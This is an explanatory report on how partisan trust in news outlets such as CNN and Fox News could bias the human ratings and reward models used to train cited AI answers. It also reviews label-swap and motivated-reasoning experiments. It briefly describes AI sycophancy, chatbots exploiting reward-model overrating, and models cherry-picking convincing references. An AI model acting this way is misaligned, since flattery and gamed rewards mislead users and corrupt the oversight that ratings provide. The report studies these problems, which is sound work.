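# Partisan and motivated judgments of source credibility, and what they do to human ratings of AI answers

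## Background: credibility judgments and the human ratings that train AI systems

Source credibility is how trustworthy and competent a person judges a publisher, author or expert to be. Americans' judgments of news publishers differ sharply by party. This now matters to AI companies because they train chatbots partly on the choices of raters, who are hired workers or ordinary users that score or compare AI answers. Many of those answers cite sources, so raters see publishers' names next to the claims.

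Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each compare the same two AI answers to the question of whether background checks on every gun sale reduce gun deaths. The answers closely match in content and length, but one cites CNN and the other cites Fox News. The Democrat prefers the answer that cites CNN, and the Republican prefers the one that cites Fox News.

The case is invented, but the partisan gap in trust is real. In March 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 9,482 US adults about 30 outlets for *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*. Among Democrats, 58% trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it; among Republicans, 21% trusted it and 58% distrusted it. Fox News was trusted by 56% of Republicans and distrusted by 64% of Democrats. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) reports an 85-point party gap for each network in net trust, the share who trust an outlet minus the share who distrust it.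 These surveys measure opinions about outlets in general. Someone who distrusts Fox News can still read a particular Fox article fairly, so the surveys alone do not predict what the two raters will do.

For the Democrat, CNN is a congenial source, one whose politics or conclusion matches the reader's own, and Fox News is an uncongenial one. Gun control is a contested topic, meaning one on which political groups disagree about facts, values or both. People disagree both about whether a given law saves lives and about how to weigh any lives saved against a right to own guns.

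The two raters' choices don't show whether they engaged in motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, beyond what one's prior beliefs justify. A Republican who has caught CNN in several mistakes about firearms has a reason to discount its next story on guns. That rater would pick the same Fox answer as someone who has no such reason and simply dislikes CNN's politics.

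### Three judgments inside one rating

A rater may choose between two cited answers based on whether the claim is true, whether the cited page supports it, or whether the source is reliable. An answer can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might cite an irrelevant page from a careful newspaper, or a partisan blog that accurately quotes a correct statistic.

A page can also support a false claim. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions and backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. When they asked it what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular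 misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to be plausible and supported, while raters who had the correct answers judged only 22.2% to be truthful and informative. Comments from the raters suggested that they knew some of the "supported" claims were false.

An outlet's reliability is how often it gets things right, while its credibility is how reliable a person believes it to be, whatever that belief is based on. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting sources, uses two terms from Fogg and Tseng (1999). Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, and reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about the source. A rater can judge both without opening the page.

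### How choices become a reward model

Developers usually ask raters to choose between two answers instead of grading each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, explains that comparisons are often easier to make and more reliable than scores. Developers must then convert the choices into numbers that a training program can use.

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their match results. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, d:

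P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = score of A − score of B

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point above B, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) scaled its scores this way. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction.

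The model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is choosing. If the only raters are the Democrat and the Republican in the gun-control case, who make opposite choices, the CNN answer and the Fox answer get the same score, as they would if neither rater had a preference.

Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers estimate them with a second system, called a reward model, which learns from raters' choices to predict which answer they would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. They show it pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and adjust it so that the chosen answer scores higher. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the rater's choice, so it is close to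 zero when that probability is high and grows large as the probability approaches zero.

The developers then use the reward model to get higher-scoring answers from the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method is to draw many answers from the chatbot without further training and keep the one with the highest score. Nakano and colleagues tried both. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same chatbot 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the chatbot trained with reinforcement learning to answers from the original chatbot 58% of the time.

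Training on human ratings moves a chatbot toward whatever earned high scores, including answers that raters liked for poor reasons. Researchers often explain sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, in this way. Developers limit the training with a penalty for drifting too far from the original system, because a chatbot optimized hard enough will find answers that the reward model overrates.

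### How raters came to judge citations

WebGPT was one of the first systems to go through this process with citations in its answers. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser that let it search with Bing, follow links and copy out passages. It then had to answer the question from the passages it had collected. Each reference consisted of the page's title, its domain name and the extract. The references were included largely so that raters could judge accuracy without researching every question themselves.

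To compare two answers, a contractor read one with its references, rated the trustworthiness of each reference the answer relied on, and marked how well the references supported each claim. The contractor then did the same for the other answer, compared the two on several qualities, and gave a verdict on overall usefulness. Each pair took about ten minutes, and in nine of ten comparisons most of the steps before the verdict were optional. The team collected around 21,500 comparisons from 56 contractors. The five busiest supplied about half of the demonstration and comparison data combined.

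Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the contractors' overall choice, merging "much better" with "better". They tried training it to predict some of the other judgments too, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. The contractors' opinions of particular sources could therefore affect the reward model only through their overall choice, though the model's training input included each reference's domain name.

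DeepMind was developing GopherCite at about the same time and gave its raters a narrower task. They saw a claim and one quotation, marked whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and said which of two answers they preferred. Menick and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. They kept only contractors who agreed with the researchers' own preferences on 85% of a set of test items.

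In both projects, the instructions made a rater's judgment of whether an answer was supported depend partly on whether the rater believed the answer or trusted its source. GopherCite's raters were told to mark an answer as supported only if the evidence would convince them that the whole answer was true, and not to mark it as supported if they happened to know it was false. That works for a question about where domestic goats come from. On background checks, the Democrat and the Republican "know" different things, and each could follow the instruction exactly while rejecting an answer the other accepts. Raters are also unlikely to be convinced by a quotation from an outlet they distrust. WebGPT's contractors counted a claim as supported if it was common knowledge or had a reliable reference, so their judgment of support could depend on whether they considered the source reliable.

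Both teams saw some of the difficulty. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't reflect the evidence fairly, and they did not expect everyone to agree with their rules for rating trustworthiness. Menick and colleagues let GopherCite quote any page that Google returned. They rejected a list of approved sources because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim worth making. They left claims on which society has reached no consensus as an open problem, and observed that the usual ways of cleaning up rating data can make this problem worse by reducing a range of opinions to the majority's.

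Neither project tests partisan rating well, though. Most of WebGPT's questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why some words are considered rude. Its browser also had a command for abandoning a question as controversial.

### Why the name carries weight

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the AI summaries Google places above its search results have a median of eight references, so someone comparing two such answers would have to read about sixteen pages to check every source before voting. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite earlier research by Metzger and Flanagin on why people fall back on rules of thumb when evaluating a source takes a lot of effort. Going by the publisher's name is one of the easiest such rules. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) judged the credibility of sources in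 chatbot answers by type, naming mainstream news organisations, government websites and academic papers, which people can do without reading the sources.

Sometimes a chatbot's answer names a source but doesn't link to it. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message. Among the pairs in which the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Saved conversations can lose links that the user saw on screen, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

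Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, built a public website where a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and votes for one. They fitted the votes with a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the answers. In a subset of about 800 conversations, citations that supported their claims were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.285), and irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.273). The difference would probably be wider if most voters had opened the links. But the result is correlational, and a language model sorted the citations into supporting and irrelevant, so it does not prove that voters ignored what the pages contained. King, Miroyan and Wu go further in *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, concluding that people trust answers that cite familiar websites, even when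 they do not click. That is a reasonable guess, but the votes do not record people's reasons.

### Cited answers in 2026

Since WebGPT, developers have built deep research agents, which plan an investigation, run many searches, weigh what they find and write a long report with citations. Such a report has no answer key, as *RubricEM* (2026) points out, and a human rater would need far longer than ten minutes to compare two of them properly. Developers therefore often grade the reports with rubrics, which are lists of checkable criteria for a particular question. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) pairs each training task with such a rubric.

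Language models now do much of the grading, scoring answers or sources in place of human raters. Human preferences still influence these AI judges indirectly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people's choices shape the rubrics that a large language model uses to score reports during training. People also still vote on answers directly. Miroyan and colleagues released 12,652 votes in 2025, and by January 29, 2026, Arena's (2026) leaderboard for chatbots with web search was based on 183,043 votes across 19 models.

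### From politics to what a model cites

The two raters' politics can change what an AI system cites only if their politics affect their ratings and those ratings affect which sources the system cites. Evidence for one of these links is not evidence for the other.

For politics to affect credibility ratings, raters would have to judge the same content differently because of the name attached to it, or think better of a source because they like its conclusion. Researchers can test this without any AI, for instance with a label swap, which shows people identical content under different publisher names or under none. If the ratings differ, researchers still have to work out how much of the difference is bias and how much is a sensible use of what people already believe about the publisher.

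The other link runs from those ratings to what a model learns to cite. Raters' opinions of an outlet must change their choice between two whole answers often enough, and in a consistent enough direction, for the reward model to learn an association with the outlet's name. Optimization must then make the chatbot cite that outlet more. Other features of the answers also affect the outcome at every stage. In the Search Arena votes, an answer's length was more strongly associated with winning (0.334) than the number of sources it cited (0.209), and a Republican who dislikes CNN may still vote for the answer that cites CNN because it is longer.

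## Identical articles under different publisher names

CNN and Fox News publish different articles, so a Democrat who rates Fox's coverage lower may be reacting to the articles rather than the name. A label swap separates the two by showing every reader the same text under a randomly chosen publisher's name. If the groups that saw different names give answers that differ by more than chance would produce, the name caused the difference.

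### The arithmetic of a label swap

Suppose researchers ask Democrats and Republicans to rate the trustworthiness of one article about background checks, from 1 to 5. A third of each party sees it under CNN's name, a third under Fox's, and a third with no publisher at all. These average ratings are invented:

| Readers | CNN's name | Fox's name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
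| Republicans | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Democrats rate the article 0.8 points higher under CNN's name than under Fox's, and Republicans rate it 0.6 points lower. Researchers want to know how far apart those two reactions are. Statisticians call this the interaction of label and party:

(3.8 − 3.0) − (2.9 − 3.5) = 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4

An interaction of zero would mean that the swap changed both parties' ratings equally. The interaction stays at 1.4 if Republicans are harsher raters overall, which lowers both numbers in their row, or if readers of both parties think more highly of CNN, which raises both numbers in its column. Half of the interaction, 0.7, is the average gap between congenial and uncongenial names (3.65 against 2.95). Some researchers report the interaction and others the gap, so equal effects can look twice as large in one paper as in another.

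Comparison with the no-name group shows that the gap in this example comes mostly from lower ratings for the other side's outlet. Fox's name lowers Democrats' ratings of the article by 0.7 points, while CNN's name raises them by only 0.1. Among Republicans, CNN's name lowers ratings by 0.5 and Fox's raises them by 0.1. The interaction would have been the same if the names had instead raised ratings for each side's own outlet by equivalent amounts.

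Researchers can randomize the publisher's name but not the reader's party. The experiment can show that Fox's name lowered Democrats' ratings, but not that party loyalty was the reason, because Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, education and experience of each outlet.

Some researchers instead show or hide an article's true publisher. When the name is hidden, any gap between the parties' ratings comes from the articles themselves. If the gap grows when the name is shown, the name caused the increase. This method deceives no one, but researchers can't use it to learn what Democrats would think of a Fox article under CNN's name.

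### Trust ratings with names shown and hidden

The polling company Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, ran the largest experiments of this type on NewsLens, a news site they built. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) describes a four-week trial in late 2017. The site collected recent articles on politics, economics and science from seven outlets. Gallup invited 25,000 members of its survey panel and randomly divided them into four groups, which saw articles with or without the publisher's name and with or without a picture. The 3,432 participants chose articles to read and rated their trustworthiness on a scale of up to five stars.

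Across all readers, showing the name lowered the average rating only slightly, from 3.22 to 3.08 in the groups without pictures. That average conceals large and opposite movements in the two parties:

| Outlet (no pictures) | Democrats, name hidden → shown | Republicans, name hidden → shown | Gap between parties, hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 3.26 → 2.10 | 3.31 → 3.95 | 0.05 → 1.85 |
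| Breitbart News | 2.70 → 1.22 | 2.83 → 3.63 | 0.13 → 2.41 |
| The New York Times | 3.86 → 4.30 | 2.86 → 2.16 | 1.00 → 2.14 |
| The Associated Press | 3.93 → 4.22 | 3.02 → 2.58 | 0.91 → 1.64 |

Readers from the two parties gave articles from Fox and Breitbart almost the same ratings when the publisher's name was hidden, but their ratings were about two stars apart when it was shown. For articles from the Times and the Associated Press, the parties' ratings differed by about a star even with names hidden. Much of the gap for those two outlets therefore comes from the articles themselves, or from readers who recognized an outlet's style.

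Only some of the results held up in the groups that saw pictures, which serve as a repeat of the experiment. Democrats again marked Fox down by more than a star (1.19) and Breitbart by even more (1.37). But Republicans' 0.80-star bonus for Breitbart vanished, and their bonus for Fox shrank from 0.64 to 0.20. The Breitbart name lowered independents' ratings by 0.76 stars without pictures and raised them by 0.84 with pictures, which suggests a lot of noise in the smaller groups.

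Readers also chose which articles they rated. If Fox's name changed which Fox stories Democrats opened, Democrats' ratings could shift even if the name didn't affect how they judged any one story.

Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* reports a second trial during the 2020 presidential campaign, with 11 outlets, 1,550 users and 27,623 ratings. This time the site also replaced any mention of the outlet inside an article with a placeholder. Partisan readers rated congenial outlets 0.51 stars higher than uncongenial ones when names were hidden, and 1.37 stars higher when names were shown. The names therefore accounted for 0.86 stars, or 63%, of the 1.37-star gap.

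Showing publishers' names widened the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial outlets, almost entirely by lowering ratings of the uncongenial ones. In 2020, congenial outlets averaged 4.14 stars without their names and 4.20 with them, while uncongenial outlets fell from 3.63 to 2.83. Democrats lowered their ratings of conservative outlets by 0.81 stars, and Republicans lowered theirs of liberal outlets by 0.50. When Gallup reanalyzed the 2017 ratings in the same way, names also raised ratings of congenial outlets. Republicans gave conservative outlets 0.51 stars more when they saw the name, and Democrats gave liberal outlets 0.26 more. This bonus may have nearly disappeared by 2020 because congenial outlets were already rated above four stars out of five with names hidden, which left less room for an increase than in 2017.

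Of the people who opened at least one article on NewsLens in 2020, 84% had a four-year degree, so they were not typical Americans. In the 2017 data, the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial outlets was wider among Democrats with degrees than among Democrats without them (2.75 stars against 1.83), but narrower among Republicans with degrees than among Republicans without them (0.99 against 1.80). The 2020 trial may therefore exaggerate the difference between the parties.

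### Belief in a particular claim

Rating an article's trustworthiness is different from deciding whether something in it is true. In *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019) tested judgments of truth by showing readers the same article under different publisher names. They expected the names to matter, partly because Baum and Gussin had found in 2007 that readers thought a campaign transcript was more favorable to George W. Bush under Fox's name than under CNN's.

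In July 2017, while Congress was debating health care, Clayton and colleagues showed 3,932 people recruited online a three-sentence excerpt from a news article. The excerpt had a CNN header, a Fox header or no header. Its last sentence was either true (under the new bills, young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until 26) or false (they would lose it at 18). Everyone then rated the accuracy of the false statement from 1 to 4.

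In both parties, reading the false version raised belief in the false statement far more than either publisher's name did. Among Democrats, Fox's header reduced the false version's effect on belief by 0.20 points, the only statistically significant effect of a publisher's name. That reduction did not differ significantly from the result among Republicans, and CNN's header did not make Republicans significantly less inclined to believe the false version. Clayton and colleagues concluded that the content mattered more than the source.

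The experiment could easily have missed a modest partisan effect. Clayton and colleagues deliberately chose a provision that both parties supported and that 81% of Americans already knew was part of the existing law, so many readers could answer from memory. The sample included 1,079 Republicans, or about 180 in each of the six groups. If ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be about ±0.36 points.

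German researchers also found small effects when they compared a trusted broadcaster with obscure or invented outlets. *People rely on their attitudes more than the source* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2018) describes an experiment during the 2017 German election campaign that attributed news to either a mainstream or a fringe outlet. The outlet's name did not affect whether people believed three of the four reports, and their existing political attitudes mattered far more.

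He then ran a second experiment with Paul Bauer, reported in *Distrust in name only* (where his surname appears as Clemm). They showed 1,980 Germans a true but little-read story about refugees' families. Half saw it as a report by Tagesschau, the public broadcaster's news program, and half as a report by an invented outlet, "Nachrichten 360". Belief in the story was just over 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to Tagesschau. The difference was much larger when participants rated their trust in each outlet directly, at 1.2 points on a five-point scale. People who say they distrust a source may still believe most of what it reports.

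### When a name adds information

*Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) offers an explanation for effects this small. A publisher's name should change a reader's judgment only if it conflicts with the impression the headline gives. If a headline sounds absurd and comes from a site the reader distrusts, seeing the name should make no difference.

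They first showed 562 Americans 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. Some people saw no publisher, some saw the publisher's web address in small gray text, and some saw a large banner with its logo. Neither the address nor the logo significantly changed how accurate people thought the headlines were. A second study of 1,845 people compared only the gray text and the banner, and again found no difference.

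Dias and colleagues also found no evidence that the banner affected supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton differently, including for a headline from Fox News. However, they compared the banner with the gray text, which also named the publisher, so they tested the effect of making a name more prominent, not of revealing a hidden one.

To test their explanation, Dias and colleagues asked some people how much they trusted various publishers, and asked others how accurate headlines from those publishers seemed when the publisher's name wasn't shown. The two ratings matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73 for the original 24 headlines, and 0.53 and 0.43 in two samples that rated a broader set of 600 headlines.

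They then showed 2,007 people 30 headlines each, with or without the publisher's name. Naming the publisher lowered the perceived accuracy of plausible headlines from hyperpartisan and fake-news sites, and raised that of implausible headlines from mainstream outlets. It made little difference when a headline was about as plausible as its publisher would suggest. Part of this pattern may be an artifact, because the researchers used the no-name group's ratings both to measure a headline's plausibility and to calculate how much the name changed its perceived accuracy. A headline that happened to get generous ratings in that group would look plausible and then seem to lose credibility when the publisher was named.

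Dias and colleagues fact-checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites. They found 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false, with no evidence either way on the other 21. Seeing the publishers' names would have made readers doubt more true headlines than false ones, which is one argument for hiding names from raters.

Meta-analyses differ on whether showing a source helps people tell true news from false. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people distinguished the two better when a source was displayed (a coefficient of 0.44), and that Republicans benefited more than Democrats. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that displayed sources and those that did not, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction (−0.22). Studies that display sources also differ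 from those that don't in their headlines and participants, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

*What's in a Label?* (2020) reports that readers found a partisan story more credible when its ideology did not match the outlet's. A story that favors gun control may therefore seem more credible from Fox than from a liberal outlet, even though many people who like its conclusion dislike Fox.

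### Choosing what to read

Most NewsLens users read widely. In 2020, when publisher names were visible, a partisan reader who opened 100 articles would have opened 36 from congenial outlets, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from uncongenial ones. After accounting for article length, readers spent only about ten seconds longer on congenial articles than on uncongenial ones, and this difference disappeared when names were hidden. Readers were much more selective about sharing. They were more than twice as likely to share a congenial article they had opened as an uncongenial one, but only when they could see the publisher's name.

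In a 2024 poster, *The Effect of Brand Attribution on Partisan News Consumption*, Longmire-Monford and Howard found that publisher names mattered more. They ran five experiments, with plans registered in advance, in which people chose between headlines or said which they would want to read. One experiment gave 409 people pairs of real Fox and CNN headlines about the same story. Conservatives leaned toward Fox and liberals toward CNN when the names were attached, but this pattern disappeared without them.

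In another experiment, with 1,600 people, the researchers wrote their own headlines about gay rights, immigration, election integrity and abortion. They paired each liberal headline with a conservative one, and sometimes put Fox's name on the liberal headline and CNN's on the conservative one. Conservatives were more likely to choose a liberal headline if it carried Fox's name, and liberals were more likely to choose a conservative headline if it carried CNN's. In the last two experiments, statistical tests suggested that the names worked by changing how credible the source seemed. The poster gives the direction of these effects but few of their sizes.

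The amount of choice probably explains much of the contrast with NewsLens. Its users browsed about 100 articles a day, so they could follow their interests across topics and outlets. Longmire-Monford and Howard's readers chose from pairs, and in the experiments with real headlines both headlines were about the same story, so readers had little to go on besides the publisher's name and the wording. People comparing two AI answers to the same question are in a similar position.

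### Changing what readers know about an outlet

People may react to a real publisher's name because of its politics, its record or how familiar it is. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, tried to isolate credibility by inventing an outlet called "24hr Nation". They surveyed 2,497 Americans in October 2020 and followed up twice, with 1,635 remaining at the end. Some people read that the outlet had won an award for independent journalism and, later, that it met every standard of a fictional media monitor. Others read that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award" and had severely violated those standards. A control group saw only its name and logo.

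Critical descriptions reduced trust in the outlet by 0.55 points on a five-point scale compared with the control group, and about half of the effects remained roughly six days later. People who leaned Republican responded more to praise, and people who leaned Democratic responded more to criticism.

Credibility had a less consistent effect on persuasion. Everyone read articles presented as the work of 24hr Nation's editorial board, some of which argued for a policy. Praise for the outlet did not make an article on short-time work, a type of wage subsidy, significantly more persuasive, but it seemed to make an article in favor of gun rights more persuasive. Compared with an unrelated article, the gun rights article left readers who knew nothing about the outlet 0.22 points further from its position, and left readers who had seen the praise 0.34 points closer. This difference was significant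 in a simple analysis (p = 0.02) but not after adjusting for readers' characteristics (p = 0.15).

The result for an article favoring trade protection was stronger but hard to interpret. Praise for the outlet made the article more persuasive, and there were signs that criticism did too. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess suggest that both descriptions may have made the outlet more familiar, regardless of their effect on its credibility.

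Readers also judge unfamiliar outlets by what they publish. In the German experiment with the invented outlet, *Believing and sharing information by fake sources* (Bauer and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2020) also varied whether a source's earlier reports had agreed with the reader's views. People were more likely to believe a new report if the earlier ones had agreed with them, but only when the source was fake. A few reports probably cannot change what Germans think of a broadcaster they have known for years.

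*In Diversity We Trust?* (DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul, 2025) varied a newsroom's politics instead. According to Petrova (2025), in *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds*, participants saw a short description of a news outlet and a graphic showing its journalists as either evenly balanced politically or dominated by one side. A control group received no political information. The first two of the three experiments used a real program, *The National Desk*. The third used an invented network and got the same results.

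Democrats and Republicans both distrusted newsrooms dominated by the other side. Neither group trusted a newsroom dominated by its own side more than a balanced one or one whose politics were unknown. The 2020 NewsLens ratings similarly showed a penalty without a bonus. Favoritism could still exist but be hidden by a competing preference, since a Democrat may like having Democratic journalists and also think that a one-sided newsroom does worse work. Participants read no articles, so these experiments measure trust in an outlet, not in its reporting.

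Such experiments can also vary a bias rating instead of a publisher's name. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 1,000 people rated 21 political headlines. Some saw bias ratings from Ground News (left, center or right), some saw the same ratings reversed, some saw a credibility assessment by ChatGPT, and the rest saw none of these. As the title indicates, ChatGPT's assessments had more influence than Ground News's ratings.

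### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people read, whose name was on it and what they had to judge:

| Study | What people saw | Participants | Judgment | Effect of the name or description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup/Knight Foundation, 2017 trial | Full articles, true name shown or hidden | 3,432 | Trust | Party gap for Fox grew from 0.05 to 1.85 stars (no pictures) |
| Gallup/Knight Foundation, 2020 trial | Full articles, true name shown or hidden | 1,550 users | Trust or quality | Congenial–uncongenial gap grew from 0.51 to 1.37 stars |
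| Clayton and colleagues | Short excerpt under CNN, Fox or no name | 3,932 | Accuracy of a false claim | No significant difference between parties |
| Dias and colleagues, first two studies | Headlines with publisher hidden, small or prominent | 562 and 1,845 | Accuracy | None significant |
| Dias and colleagues, final study | Headlines with or without publisher | 2,007 | Accuracy | Mainly when headline and publisher were mismatched |
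| Bauer and Clemm von Hohenberg | One news report under a real or invented name | 1,980 | Belief | Just over 0.6 points of 7 |
| Longmire-Monford and Howard | Pairs of headlines under Fox, CNN or no name | 409 and 1,600 in two of five experiments | Choice of headline | Partisan choice vanished without names |
| Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess | Invented outlet, praised or criticized | 2,497, falling to 1,635 | Trust and policy opinions | Criticism cut trust by 0.55 points of 5; mixed effects on opinions |
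| DuBosar and colleagues | Newsroom's politics, no articles | Three experiments | Trust | Distrust of the other side, no favoritism |

Whether an experiment finds a partisan effect depends mostly on which outlets it uses. Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly about Fox and Breitbart, so their ratings diverge when those names are shown. Many people in both parties recognize the difference between fake-news sites and mainstream newspapers, so an experiment that compares them may find that names have a large effect but that the effect differs little by party. An invented outlet has no political reputation unless the researchers give it one.

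Plausibility and prior knowledge limit how much a publisher's name affects readers' judgments. Clayton and colleagues used well-known names, but many of their readers already knew the insurance rule. Names should matter more for claims that readers cannot check from memory, such as an estimate of how many deaths a gun law prevents.

It is harder to tell whether the length of the text matters. The biggest effects in these experiments came from NewsLens, where people could read the whole article, and some of the smallest came from headlines, even though people might be expected to rely more on names when they have less to judge by. But NewsLens also asked a different question and let people choose what to rate, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of length.

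Much of the difference probably comes from what participants were asked. The 0.80-star penalty for uncongenial names in the 2020 NewsLens trial is 20% of the distance from one star to five. Clayton and colleagues' one significant effect is 7% of their accuracy scale. In the German experiment, the same people's stated trust in Tagesschau and the invented outlet differed by 30% of the scale, while their belief in the identical report differed by about 10%.

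On this evidence, a publisher's politics would affect WebGPT's contractors more when they rated a reference's trustworthiness than when they marked whether it supported a claim.

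## Judging an expert or outlet by its conclusion

A label swap changes the publisher but not the text. Researchers can also keep the author, publisher and credentials the same and change the conclusion. If readers then think less of the source when they dislike its conclusion, its reputation can't be the reason, because everyone has the same information about it.

In the gun-control case, both AI answers might cite the same criminologist. Half of a group of Democrats read that she found background checks reduce gun deaths, and the other half read that she found no effect. If more people in the first half consider her a real expert, the difference comes from the finding they read.

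### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran the best-known early experiment of this kind. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong and consistent views, half of them in favor and half opposed. Each student read two studies the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

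One study compared murder rates in neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other followed murder rates over time. The state comparison supported deterrence in the version some students saw and counted against it in the version others saw, so a weakness in either method could not by itself make one conclusion look better.

Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure in detail and repeat it with updated materials. In their version of the study of neighboring states, the murder rate was higher in the death-penalty state in eight of ten pairs. Critics object that a different ten pairs might have given the opposite result, and the researchers reply that a second set showed the same pattern in seven of ten. Readers could therefore use the objection to reject the study or the reply to accept it, depending on which they wanted to do.

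Students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, from −8 to 8:

| Readers | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues, 24 supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Lord and colleagues, 24 opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Guess and Coppock, 50 supporters | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| Guess and Coppock, 68 opponents | −0.56 | 2.25 | −2.81 |

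Each group of students rated the study it agreed with as better and more convincing. The two differences average 2.45 points, or about 15% of the scale's range. The penalty for disliked publishers' names in the 2020 NewsLens trial was 20%, so a disliked conclusion and a disliked publisher seem to lower ratings by roughly the same amount. Lord and colleagues had picked students with strong opinions, which could have inflated the gap, but Guess and Coppock found a slightly larger one among 118 people they recruited online in 2014.

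We can't tell from these ratings whether readers marked the unwelcome study down or the welcome one up, because there is no neutral group to compare them with. Zero can't safely be treated as neutral either, since three of the Stanford students' four average ratings were negative, while three of the online readers' four were positive.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a similar pattern outside the death penalty debate. In four studies using essays on two controversial issues, people rated the essays they agreed with substantially higher.

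Scientific training doesn't remove the effect. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and surveyed practicing scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups judged research reports to be better when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. Among the graduate students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs, and larger for general verdicts on a report's quality than for narrow questions, such as whether the randomization was adequate. The larger effect on general verdicts is a bad sign for a system like WebGPT, whose reward model learned only from contractors' overall choice between two answers.

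### Experts with identical credentials

In the death-penalty experiments, people rated studies. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) asked about the scientist instead. They wanted to explain why members of the public persistently disagree about facts on which expert scientists largely agree, and they proposed that people's values affect whom they recognize as an expert.

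The study grouped a large, nationally representative sample of US adults by cultural values instead of party. One scale ran from hierarchical (comfortable with rank and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to oppose gun control and to be skeptical of environmental dangers, since accepting them would invite limits on business. Egalitarian communitarians usually support gun control and take environmental dangers seriously.

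Participants imagined that a friend was deciding what to think about a disputed issue and planned to read a book about it. They saw the author's credentials and a passage from the book, then said whether they considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The researchers invented one author for each of three issues: climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Each author held a doctorate from one leading university, was a professor at another, and had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences.

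These credentials stayed the same, but some participants read a passage describing the risk as serious, while others read one describing it as slight or unproven. The criminologist, for instance, wrote either that concealed handguns lead to more crime or that they deter it.

The position an author took had a large effect on whether people considered him an expert. Egalitarian communitarians were much more likely to accept the climate scientist as an expert when he wrote that the danger was real, while hierarchical individualists were much more likely to do so when he wrote that the evidence was uncertain. The two groups split in the same way over the nuclear engineer and the criminologist.

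None of the participants could have known these authors, so nobody had caught them in earlier mistakes. But the question combined trustworthiness and knowledge. A participant who thought the criminologist knew his field but was slanting the evidence would have had to reject him, just like one who thought he was incompetent.

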